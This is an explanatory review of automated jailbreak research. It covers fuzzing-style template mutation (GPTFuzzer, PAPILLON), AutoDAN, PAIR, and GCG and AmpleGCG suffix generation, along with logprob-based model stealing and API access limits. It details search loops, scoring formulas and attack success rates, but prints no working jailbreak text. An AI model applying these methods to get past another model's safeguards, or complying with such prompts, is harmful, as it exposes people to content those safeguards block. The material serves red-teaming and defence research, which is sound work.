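# Automated Black-Box Jailbreaks by Template Mutation and Suffix Generation: How They Work, What Explains Them and How Far They Transfer

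## What a jailbreak is and what an attacker of a closed model can observe

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand and shared them online, but programs now do much of the searching. Template mutation programs repeatedly rewrite reusable framing text and keep the versions that work. Dynamic suffix generation programs produce a new string to append to each request. Both can run against a commercial model whose internals the attacker can't see. People often claim that these methods find jailbreaks without explaining why they work, and that a jailbreak found on one model tends to work on others. Testing either claim requires some idea of how a chat model produces text and how much of that process an outsider can observe.

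### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and adds one token to the text. Then it repeats the process on the longer text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write one step of this as

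f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the text so far and g(p) is the hidden state, a list of h numbers that the model computes from that text. The matrix W converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers in its first versions. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

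probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model's reply can start with only one of two tokens. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other begins a compliant answer and has a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a change in the prompt raises the second score to 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Refusal is still more likely, but it matters a good deal whether an attacker can see this shift.

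The model receives some text that the chat window doesn't show. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model processes the whole conversation as a single sequence. The sequence starts with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in turn, with special tokens marking the boundaries. The user controls only their own messages, and most jailbreaks go in them.

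Training sets the scores in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and it learns toxic and dangerous material in the process. Developers then train it on example replies written by people. Next, people compare candidate replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. The preferred replies are helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. A refusal is therefore an ordinary continuation that training has made very probable after certain inputs, and the model remains capable of producing the harmful answer.

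Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to gaps in this training. A prompt can set helpfulness against harmlessness, and the model may favor helpfulness, a problem researchers call competing objectives. In mismatched generalization, the model may understand a request in an unusual form that is unlike anything it learned to refuse, because the preference data are much narrower than the pretraining text. Peláez-González and colleagues add a lack of robustness to these two established hypotheses, proposing that small changes to the input can make the model answer where training examples of harmful requests are sparse. They also acknowledge that the literature does not yet explain well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

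### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Google's Gemma has white-box access to it, meaning they hold the model itself. With the weights, the numbers set during training, an attacker can calculate how probable any reply is. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how changes to the input would affect that probability and so suggest which token to try next. They can record activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and compare them between a prompt that fails and one that succeeds. Because they control the software, they can also write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which vendors of closed models generally prevent. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that a white-box attacker can even retrain the model, which makes a clever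 prompt largely unnecessary.

Gray-box access is a looser term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) applies it to anything between full knowledge of a model and almost none, including knowledge of its architecture but not its parameters. Jailbreak research often uses the term more narrowly. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) defines a gray-box attack as one that uses partial internal signals, such as the log probabilities of tokens, without access to parameters or gradients. (A log probability is the logarithm of a token's probability, and many services report it in that form.) In the example of the two competing tokens, a gray-box attacker who calls the model once with each prompt sees 12% for the first and 27% for the second. The attacker then knows which prompt came closer, even if the model refused both times.

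An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the responses. Both prompts in the example usually return a refusal, so one refusal from each doesn't show which prompt is better. The attacker can repeat each prompt and count the responses that aren't refusals, but separating a 12% rate from a 27% rate by two standard errors takes about 54 responses to each prompt. If the service always picks the most probable token, repeating a prompt reveals nothing new. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) assume this strict form of black-box access in *AutoJailbreak*, where the attacker knows neither the next-token probabilities nor the service's sampling settings.

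An outsider who sees a refusal often cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the exchange. Commercial services may run classifiers over both the user's input and the model's output, a defense that NIST describes. Model refusals and filters call for different attacks, and an explanation of one would not explain the other.

### Why closed models return little but text

Vendors of the leading models never offered gradients or weights to the public, but several used to return log probabilities. That has changed. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compiled a list of what recent closed models return through their application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels by which other software calls them:

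| Model | Release | Log probabilities per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | up to 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | up to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | up to 5, in some configurations |
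| All Claude models | | none |

OpenAI's later flagship models no longer give attackers log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, in GPT-6.2 Astra. These models write a long chain of reasoning tokens before they answer, and the API returns at most a summary of it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes this restriction to safety. An attacker therefore cannot see most of the text that led up to the answer.

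No frontier API exposes hidden states or attention (the internal weighting of earlier tokens), according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). This also hampers legitimate measurement. Thirteen of the methods in the paper's benchmark need these signals or token probabilities, and none of the thirteen could run on the three closed models it covered.

Some closed models return log probabilities as well as text. For example, some of OpenAI's cheaper models, including GPT-6 Luna, still let developers switch reasoning off, and the rule against log probabilities does not apply in that setting. Practice varies even more across the wider market. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that answered a one-token request, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when asked.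 A method that needs log probabilities therefore has many targets, but they include few of the most capable commercial models.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since models are expensive to train, and they also cite safety, since more information makes a model easier to attack. Carlini and colleagues gave them a concrete reason to restrict access to probabilities. Every vector of logits is the product of the final matrix W and a hidden state of h numbers, so the vectors all lie in an h-dimensional space, however large the vocabulary. An attacker who collects enough of them can find h by counting the independent directions. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the logits from the few log probabilities that the API returned, using a setting that lets users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. They recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change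 of coordinates, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 log probabilities from even a single call can reveal the number format in which a model computes its scores. NIST lists limits on such outputs among the defenses against direct attacks, but notes that they can also interfere with beneficial uses. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 gives no reason for its own rule on these outputs, so the motive for the latest withdrawals can only be inferred.

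### Templates and suffixes

A template is reusable text with a slot into which any request can go. It surrounds or introduces the request, typically with a fictional scenario, a role for the model to play or a required format. A suffix is a string that follows the request. In outline:

- Template: [framing text][request], or [framing text][request][more framing text]
- Suffix: [request][string]

Lu and colleagues write the template case as P_J = P_I ⊕ T, where P_I is the request, T the template and P_J the finished prompt. The symbol ⊕ means that the request replaces the placeholder in T. For a suffix s, the finished prompt is the request followed by s.

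Templates are usually readable prose, and *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) attributes their popularity in online communities partly to people being able to interpret them. Suffixes can be readable too, but the best-known ones came from gradient searches over individual tokens and look like gibberish.

The form of an attack does not show what access was needed to create it. A researcher can compute a suffix using the gradients of an open model, the source model, and then send the finished string to a closed one, the target. Sending the string requires only black-box access, but computing it requires white-box access to the source model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classifies such strings as white-box transferable attacks, separate from black-box attacks that use templates or have a second language model write the prompts. Reports of "black-box"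 success do not always make this distinction.

### Judges, success rates, universality and transfer

Whatever the form of the attack, a judge reads the target's response and labels it a successful jailbreak or a failure. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. In a black-box search, the attacker cannot see the target's probabilities, so the judge also provides the only score.

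The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. If one template gets a harmful answer to 40 out of 100 requests, its ASR is 40%. ASR depends heavily on the judge and on how many tries the attacker gets.

Universality is the degree to which one template or suffix works on many requests to the same model. Transfer is an attack's success on something it was not developed for, such as another request, a different model, a later version or a system with added defenses. NIST uses "transferable" more narrowly, for attacks that affect models other than the one they were found on.

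### Why developers automate the search

Developers and independent evaluators also look for jailbreaks, because they want to find weaknesses before attackers do. This work is usually called red-teaming, and for a long time experts did it by writing prompts by hand. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how such prompts can go out of date. A hand-written template drew a harmful answer from an early version of GPT-3.5, but the same prompt drew a refusal after OpenAI upgraded the model. A tester who reran a test suite built around that template would have recorded an improvement whether or not the upgraded model had other weaknesses.

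The decay is partly caused by the testing itself. Developers train their models on the attacks that red teams report, so some of the old tests stop working after each round of training. Yu and colleagues assembled 100 questions for which none of 77 hand-written templates worked on either Llama 2 or a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They chose the questions for this property, so the result can't be used to estimate how often hand-written templates fail in general. It does show that a model can pass every test in a standard collection. Testers therefore also need to know whether new variants would work, and writing those by hand for each release is slow.

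Automated attacks replace the human prompt writer with a loop. NIST describes a loop in which an attacker model generates prompts, the target responds, and a judge scores the responses to guide the next prompts. This requires only query access to each part, and nobody has to refine the prompts by hand. Evaluators can therefore rerun the loop whenever a developer changes the model, which matters because, as NIST notes, an evaluation measures vulnerability only at a particular moment.

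A developer has white-box access to its own model and could use stronger methods, but black-box search tests what a stranger with an ordinary account could achieve. Outside evaluators who lack the weights may have to use it. Yu and colleagues offered their program to red teams for this kind of testing and built it on fuzzing, a decades-old way of testing software with mutated inputs.

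## Template mutation as a search over reusable text

Template mutation treats writing a jailbreak as a search problem. The program keeps a pool of templates, called seeds, and uses a selection rule to pick one. A mutation operator turns it into a new template. The program puts a request in the new template's slot, sends the finished prompt to the target model and passes the response to a judge. If the judge counts the response as a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool, and the program may later mutate it too. Otherwise, the program discards it. The loop ends when the program reaches its goal or runs out of queries.

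The pool, the selection rule, the operators and the judge all have counterparts in software fuzzing, on which Yu and colleagues based their design.

### Fuzzing, and what changes when the target is a language model

Fuzzing got its name from a project at the University of Wisconsin. One of the researchers had logged on to a work computer from home on a rainy night, and noise on the telephone line added stray characters to the commands. The researchers were surprised that these characters crashed programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up by feeding random characters to 88 standard programs on several versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung on each version. The researchers counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that finished normally passed even if its output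 was wrong.

Many later fuzzers make small changes to valid inputs, such as a working image file. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms. A seed is an input, usually well-formed, that the fuzzer modifies to produce test cases. The seed pool is the collection of seeds, which some fuzzers add to as they run. A bug oracle is a program that decides whether a run has violated a security policy, and the judge in a jailbreak search is one.

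Some fuzzers use only a program's inputs and outputs, but a gray-box fuzzer such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool first released in 2013, also records code coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input causes to run. AFL treats new coverage as a sign of progress. It keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, because changing that input further may reach a bug deeper in the program.

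Language models have no obvious equivalent of code coverage. Even someone with the weights would find few branches to count, since a standard network performs much the same calculation whatever the text is about. A jailbreak search therefore has to use the judge's verdict in place of both crashes and coverage. A harmful response counts as a crash and is also the only reason to keep a template, so the program discards a variant that comes closer to working but still gets a refusal.

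### The seeds, operators and judge of GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues introduced the best-known program of this kind in *GPTFUZZER* (2023) and published a revised version, LLM-Fuzzer, in 2024. Both versions start with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. The researchers left out templates that would need editing for each new request and condensed those that took several turns of conversation into one message.

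AFL changes its seeds by flipping bits and moving blocks of data, which would turn a template into nonsense. GPTFuzzer instead gives the rewriting to a second language model, a version of GPT-3.5, with one of five instructions:

- Generate: write a new template in a similar style but with different content.
- Crossover: blend two templates into one.
- Expand: add material at the beginning of a template.
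- Shorten: condense a template while keeping its meaning.
- Rephrase: reword a template's sentences while keeping their meaning.

The program chooses among the operators at random. Because the helper model samples its output, the same operator can also produce many variants of one template.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the templates the operators produce often share expressions and structure with the old ones, which makes it hard to discover a new kind of attack. The operators also leave the request itself unchanged, so a keyword filter could still catch it.

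The judge needs a definition of success, because a successful jailbreak is less clear-cut than a program crash. Yu and colleagues divided responses into four groups. In a full refusal, the model declines outright. In a partial refusal, it adopts the template's role but withholds the harmful content. Partial compliance includes the harmful content with warnings, and full compliance includes it without any. Both kinds of compliance count as jailbreaks.

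Four researchers spent about three days applying these definitions by hand to 7,700 responses. They used 80% of the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. On the other 20%, which came from questions that were not in its training data, the classifier matched the human labels 96% of the time. GPT-4 matched them 92% of the time, but it took 87 minutes to judge 1,540 responses, while the classifier took 37 seconds. Speed matters because the judge has to label every response in the search.

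Even a low error rate can produce many false successes when the program stops at the first response the judge accepts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 refusal in 100, independently each time, a search in which every response is a refusal would still report a success within 225 queries about 90% of the time. The actual classifier wrongly accepted 2.7% of the validation responses that humans had labeled as not jailbroken. Flat refusals are probably easier to recognize than the average response in that set, so the true risk may be much lower. Yu and colleagues list misclassification among the limitations of their method, since it can misguide the search and distort the final count.

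### Choosing which template to rewrite

If the program picks seeds at random, it uses many queries on weak ones. If it always picks the seed with the best record, it can keep choosing one that succeeded early by chance over better ones it has rarely tried. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines while still learning how much each one pays. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) treats seed selection in ordinary software fuzzing this way.

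LLM-Fuzzer gives each template a score:

score = r/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has selected the template or one of its descendants for rewriting, and r is the total reward from the resulting variants. N is the same count for the template's parent. A variant earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 if not. The first term is therefore the average success of a template's offspring, not of the template itself. The second term is a bonus for templates the program has rarely selected, and it shrinks as n grows.

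Suppose two templates have the same parent and N is 12. Six of the ten variants made from template A succeeded, and one of the two made from template B did.

- A: 6/10 + √(2 ln 12 / 10) = 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30
- B: 1/2 + √(2 ln 12 / 2) = 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08

The program picks B even though A has the better average, because two trials are too few to judge how good B is. If the next three variants of B all fail, B's score falls to 1.24 and A's rises slightly to 1.34, so the program returns to A. The 2023 version's formula had n + 1 in place of n under the square root and a constant that set the size of the bonus. It would also pick B first if that constant were 1.

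A template's parent matters because the program stores its templates as a tree. The original seeds branch from a common root, and each successful variant branches from the template that produced it. Standard Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score. It repeats this until it reaches a template with no children, then rewrites that template.

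Yu and colleagues changed this procedure because it excludes too many templates. The standard version rewrites only templates at the end of a branch, so once a template has produced a successful variant, the program can never choose it again, however good it is. Their version, MCTS-Explore, has a small chance at each step of stopping early and rewriting the template it has reached.

Standard search can also keep extending a single line of descent. MCTS-Explore discourages this by giving a success less reward the deeper it occurs in the tree, down to a fixed minimum. In a made-up example with a penalty of 0.15 per level and a minimum of 0.3, a success at depth two would earn 0.7, and one at depth six would earn the minimum of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

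Both changes give up some short-term success for variety. A search that keeps refining one family of templates can miss a better one. Variety also helps the final collection, since similar templates are likely to fail on the same requests.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The 2024 experiments targeted a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, both now several generations old. Yu and colleagues used the 100 questions on which all 77 seeds had failed. In the first experiment, the program worked on one question at a time and could send the target up to 500 queries for each. It found a working template for about 97 questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama 2. The average search took about 225 queries on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama 2, and cost roughly five or six cents per question.

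The seeds' complete failure on these questions makes the improvement look larger than it may be. Trying every seed once gives 77 attempts per question, while the program had up to 500. The experiment had no control that used 500 queries on the unmodified seeds, so it can't separate the effect of better templates from the effect of more attempts.

In a second experiment, the program searched for templates that work on many questions. It tried each new template on all 100 questions and used the share of successes as the reward, so a template that worked on 18 questions ranked above one that worked on 3. This gives the search some of the graded feedback that a single refusal doesn't provide, but it takes 100 queries per template, so the budget of 50,000 queries covered about 500 templates. The best template succeeded on 89% of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 58% on Llama 2. When a question counted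 as a success if any of the best five templates worked, the rates were 93% and 85%.

These percentages come from the same questions that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the templates would work on new questions. Yu and colleagues used new questions in a separate experiment on transfer to other models.

The 2023 version offers better evidence on how much the starting templates matter. Yu and colleagues took 46 questions on which every seed had failed against Llama 2 and ran the search with different starting pools, again with up to 500 queries per question:

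| Starting pool | Questions broken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The five seeds with the best record on Llama 2 | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| Seeds that had worked on at least one other question | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| All 77 seeds | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Only seeds that had never worked on Llama 2 | 21 of 46 | 359 |

The search was about eight times faster with good seeds than with the full pool. But even the seeds that had never worked on Llama 2 led to successful templates for nearly half the questions. When the program had 50,000 queries to find templates for a set of 100 questions, its best template had a success rate of 53% when it started from the failed seeds and 60% when it started from the full pool. A public collection of templates may therefore still be useful to an attacker even after a developer has trained a model to resist every template in it.

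### Which parts of the program mattered

Yu and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one component to measure what it contributes. Both versions of the program used Llama 2 for these experiments. The table gives the success rate of the best template under each selection rule.

| Selection rule | 2024 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 37% |
| Each seed in turn | 29% | 29% |
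| Bandit score without a tree | 54% | 55% |
| Standard tree search | 50% | not tested |
| MCTS-Explore (full method) | 58% | 60% |

The choice of template matters. In 2024, the full method beat random selection by 24 points, even though random selection also kept only the variants that the judge accepted. Most of the gain came from using a score to choose templates. Standard tree search did slightly worse than applying the same kind of score to a plain list, so the tree was of little use until the researchers added their two changes.

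The 2024 study removed one operator at a time, while the 2023 study kept only one at a time:

| Operator | Best template without it (2024) | Best template with it alone (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 54% | 37% |
| Crossover | 52% | 47% |
| Expand | 51% | 39% |
| Shorten | 55% | 23% |
| Rephrase | 56% | 32% |

Removing any one operator lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 points, while using only one lowered it by 13 to 37. This is probably because the operators can partly substitute for one another, though the two studies used different questions, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Shorten alone reached 23%, barely above the 20% that the best unmodified seed achieved on the same questions.

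Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The full method's 58% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the other versions varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. By that measure, the losses from removing Expand (6.4 points) and Crossover (5.5) are large, the losses from removing Shorten (2.5) and Rephrase (2.2) are not, and the 4-point advantage of MCTS-Explore over the plain bandit score is borderline.

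### Neighboring methods, and whether they mutate templates

Researchers often group GPTFuzzer with other programs that automatically write readable jailbreaks, but these programs differ in what feedback they need and in whether they produce anything reusable.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the most similar method. It starts from one handwritten jailbreak and has a language model produce varied rewrites. It then applies a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, the program selects parents, favoring prompts with higher scores, then swaps sentences between some of them and has a language model reword others.

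AutoDAN also searches at the level of words. It averages the scores of the prompts that contain each word, then averages the result with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out fluctuations. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. A version without this word-level search stopped improving early, while the full version kept improving. GPTFuzzer raises a similar concern about searches that get stuck.

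The two programs differ most in how they score a prompt. AutoDAN uses the log probability that the target will begin its reply with a chosen affirmative phrase:

S = log P(affirmative opening | prompt)

If the opening has a probability of 12% under one prompt and 27% under another, their scores are −2.12 and −1.31. The program then selects parents with a softmax over the scores, which undoes the logarithm and makes each prompt's chance of selection proportional to the probability of the opening. If these two were the only candidates, the better one would have a 69% chance of selection (0.27 divided by 0.39).

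AutoDAN mutates a template, since the text it evolves stays separate from the request and can be reused with another one. But it needs the target's probabilities, so it can't run directly on a service that returns only text. *Papillon* (2024), which presents a later fuzzing attack, calls AutoDAN gray-box for this reason, although its comparison table lists AutoDAN as black-box. An attacker without access to those probabilities would have to run AutoDAN on an open model and hope that the resulting template also works on the target.

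*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which needs only the target's text output. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for a particular request. The target answers, and a judge marks the attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the verdict, and writes a new prompt with access to the whole history. The target sees each new prompt without that history.

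PAIR's attacker model can use the text of a refusal to revise its next prompt, while GPTFuzzer reduces each response to a reward and discards the failed variant. Chao and colleagues nevertheless found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones, which suggests that a good part of PAIR's success comes from trying varied openings, and less from repeated refinement.

PAIR was limited to 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests to Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama, 51% of those to GPT-3.5 and only 4% of those to Llama 2. Its successful attacks averaged 10 queries on Vicuna and 33 on GPT-3.5. These figures don't show that PAIR is more efficient than GPTFuzzer, because the two studies used different questions, judges and query limits. Yu and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that were hard for their seeds.

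PAIR does not keep a pool of templates or mutate them. It writes each prompt around one request, with no slot for another. The reusable text in PAIR is the researchers' instructions to the attacker model, which the search never changes.

PAPILLON lies between the two. It borrows MCTS-Explore from GPTFuzzer but starts with an empty template pool. First, two operators each write a new template from the request, one by inventing a role for the target and the other by inventing a setting. Successful templates go into the pool. For requests that have not yet succeeded, the program keeps using these operators and adds a third, Expand, which writes a new introduction to a stored template to suit the current request. PAPILLON also has a stricter judge than GPTFuzzer. A RoBERTa classifier first checks for harmful content, and GPT-3.5 then rates whether the response answers the request.

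Only Expand mutates an existing template, because the other two operators write new ones. The ablation in *Papillon* suggests that most of the program's success on GPT-3.5 did not depend on reworking stored templates. The program succeeded on 76% of requests with the role operator alone, on 86% with both operators that write new templates, and on 90% once Expand was added.

PAPILLON also relies on human ideas about what makes a jailbreak work, even though it starts without seeds. Its designers put invented roles and fictional settings, which are familiar from handwritten templates, into the instructions for the operators instead of into the pool.

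## From one fixed suffix to suffixes generated for each request

Template mutation starts from human-written text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a suffix search that needs no such text. GCG takes a long time and produces a single string. Later programs generate new suffixes for each request, using either a language model trained to write them or a search guided by the target's replies.

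### The loss that GCG minimizes

GCG needs a way to score a suffix that hasn't worked yet. It could use the probability of a complete harmful answer, but most requests have many possible answers, and the target may be unlikely to give the one the attacker picked. That score also wouldn't help find a suffix that works on other requests. Zou and colleagues therefore scored only the start of the reply. For each request they wrote an affirmative opening, "Sure, here is" plus a restatement of the request, and minimized its negative log probability:

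L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, and y is the opening, whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss L is 0 if the model is certain to begin with the opening, 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. AutoDAN's score is −L.

Without the restatement, the opening would be only "Sure", and a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would score well without producing anything harmful.

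GCG also assumes that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found support for this in the models of the time. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without safety training, and it produced harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers wrote the first few words of a refusal for it, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. Safety-trained models rarely gave harmful answers, but the rate rose above 50% as the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening tokens.

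Qi and colleagues also compared models' next-token probabilities before and after safety training. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a reply and much less after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. GCG's loss targets those same first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, although it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

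### Why the search needs gradients and ends with one string

A suffix is made of whole tokens, so the search can only change it by swapping one token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single swaps, and finding the exact loss for each one means running the model again. GCG narrows them down using the gradient, which estimates in a single calculation how much each swap would change the loss. The estimate is rough because it treats a jump between tokens as a small step. GCG therefore draws a random sample of the promising swaps, computes their exact losses and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It repeats this for hundreds of rounds and returns the suffix with the lowest loss.

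Liao and Sun later timed GCG on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It took 122 hours to find one suffix for each of 100 requests, or about 73 minutes per request.

GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It starts with one request, adds another each time the current suffix works on all those so far, and sums their losses. Zou and colleagues optimized a shared suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. Suffixes made separately for each request succeeded on 99% for Vicuna but only 56% for Llama 2. A shared suffix may do better because it can't rely on quirks of one request, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

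*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) retested GCG on models of different sizes, up to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and found that it succeeded less often on the larger ones.

### How a low loss can go with a refusal

GCG treats the suffix with the lowest loss as the best one. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, checked this by testing the suffixes that GCG had considered and discarded. Suffixes with lower losses were more likely to succeed, but some with very low losses failed, and many with higher losses worked.

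In the failures, the target gave high probabilities to nearly all the tokens of the affirmative opening, but not to the first. In an invented example, the opening has five tokens: "Sure", a comma, "here", "is" and "how". The table gives the probability of each token given all the earlier ones.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 ("Sure") | 10% | 60% |
| Tokens 2 to 5, each | 99% | 60% |
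| Average loss per token | 0.47 | 0.51 |

GCG would choose A. But suppose the rest of the probability for the first token goes to "Sorry", and the target always writes the most probable token. With A, the target begins with "Sorry" and refuses. The four values of 99% don't affect this output, because they apply only after the target has written "Sure". With B, the target begins with "Sure" and writes the whole opening.

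Machine learning researchers call the underlying problem exposure bias. The loss evaluates each token as if the earlier ones were correct, but when generating text, the model continues from whatever it actually wrote. To address this, Liao and Sun tried giving the first tokens more weight in the loss, but many of the failures remained.

They then tested the target with every candidate suffix GCG had evaluated, rather than only the one with the lowest loss. On 30 requests to Llama 2, the share with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77%. The search had found an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request it broke, though many differed by only one token. Some increase was inevitable with so many more attempts, but the result shows that GCG had been discarding working suffixes for requests it reported as failures.

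Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found another reason a low loss can be misleading. They ran GCG on four models, including Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and labeled 800 responses by hand. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but gave answers that were incomplete or didn't really address the request. As the loss fell, refusals became less common but these inadequate answers became more common, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

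First-token loss can't explain these failures, since the model had often written the affirmative opening. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by writing the opening for the model, which brings the loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, but success rates hardly improved. When they replaced the standard opening with ones chosen for each model, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%. GCG's results therefore depend on the opening the researchers choose as well as on the target's safety training.

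### AmpleGCG: training a generator on successful suffixes

Liao and Sun used the large collection of discarded suffixes as training examples for AmpleGCG, a language model that takes a request and generates suffixes for it.

They began with 445 requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful requests. They ran GCG on each one, saved all the candidate suffixes, then removed those that failed a keyword check or a classifier. For 318 of the requests, this left some suffixes that worked on Llama 2 and some that worked on Vicuna. They trained the Llama 2 version of the generator on 58,111 pairs of a request and a successful suffix, with at most 200 pairs per request. It started as an ordinary Llama 2 model without safety training and learned to predict the suffix from the request.

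The test set had 100 new requests. To make it hard, Liao and Sun took 56 of them from the requests for which GCG had found no working suffix against Llama 2, even with every candidate kept. An attack counted as successful if at least one suffix worked.

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Time for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
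| The same, with every candidate kept | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| The same, with the best suffix from each round kept | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 3 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

AmpleGCG's 99% success rate came from trying 200 suffixes per request. Only about 11 of them worked on a typical request, so a single suffix from the generator would usually fail.

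The table also shows that only part of the jump from 1% to 99% came from writing suffixes for each request. The 1% is unfairly low, since over half the requests were included because separate GCG searches had failed on them. The 257 shared suffixes, which were the same for every request, are a better comparison, and they broke 94%. AmpleGCG's advantage was larger on harder tests. On the 56 difficult requests, 100 generated suffixes broke 96% and the 257 shared ones broke 80%. On another benchmark, with different kinds of harm and requests phrased as questions, they broke 90% and 80% respectively. Generating suffixes for each request seems to help, but trying many suffixes accounts for much of the improvement.

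These times don't include building the generator. At the speed Liao and Sun measured for GCG, collecting candidates for 445 requests would take more than 500 hours. An attacker does this only once, and each further request takes about four seconds.

The results on the difficult requests also show that a failed search does not mean no working suffix exists. GCG evaluated a huge number of candidates for each of the 56 requests and found none that worked, but AmpleGCG broke all 56 with 1,000 tries. A tester who ran only GCG would have recorded these requests as safe.

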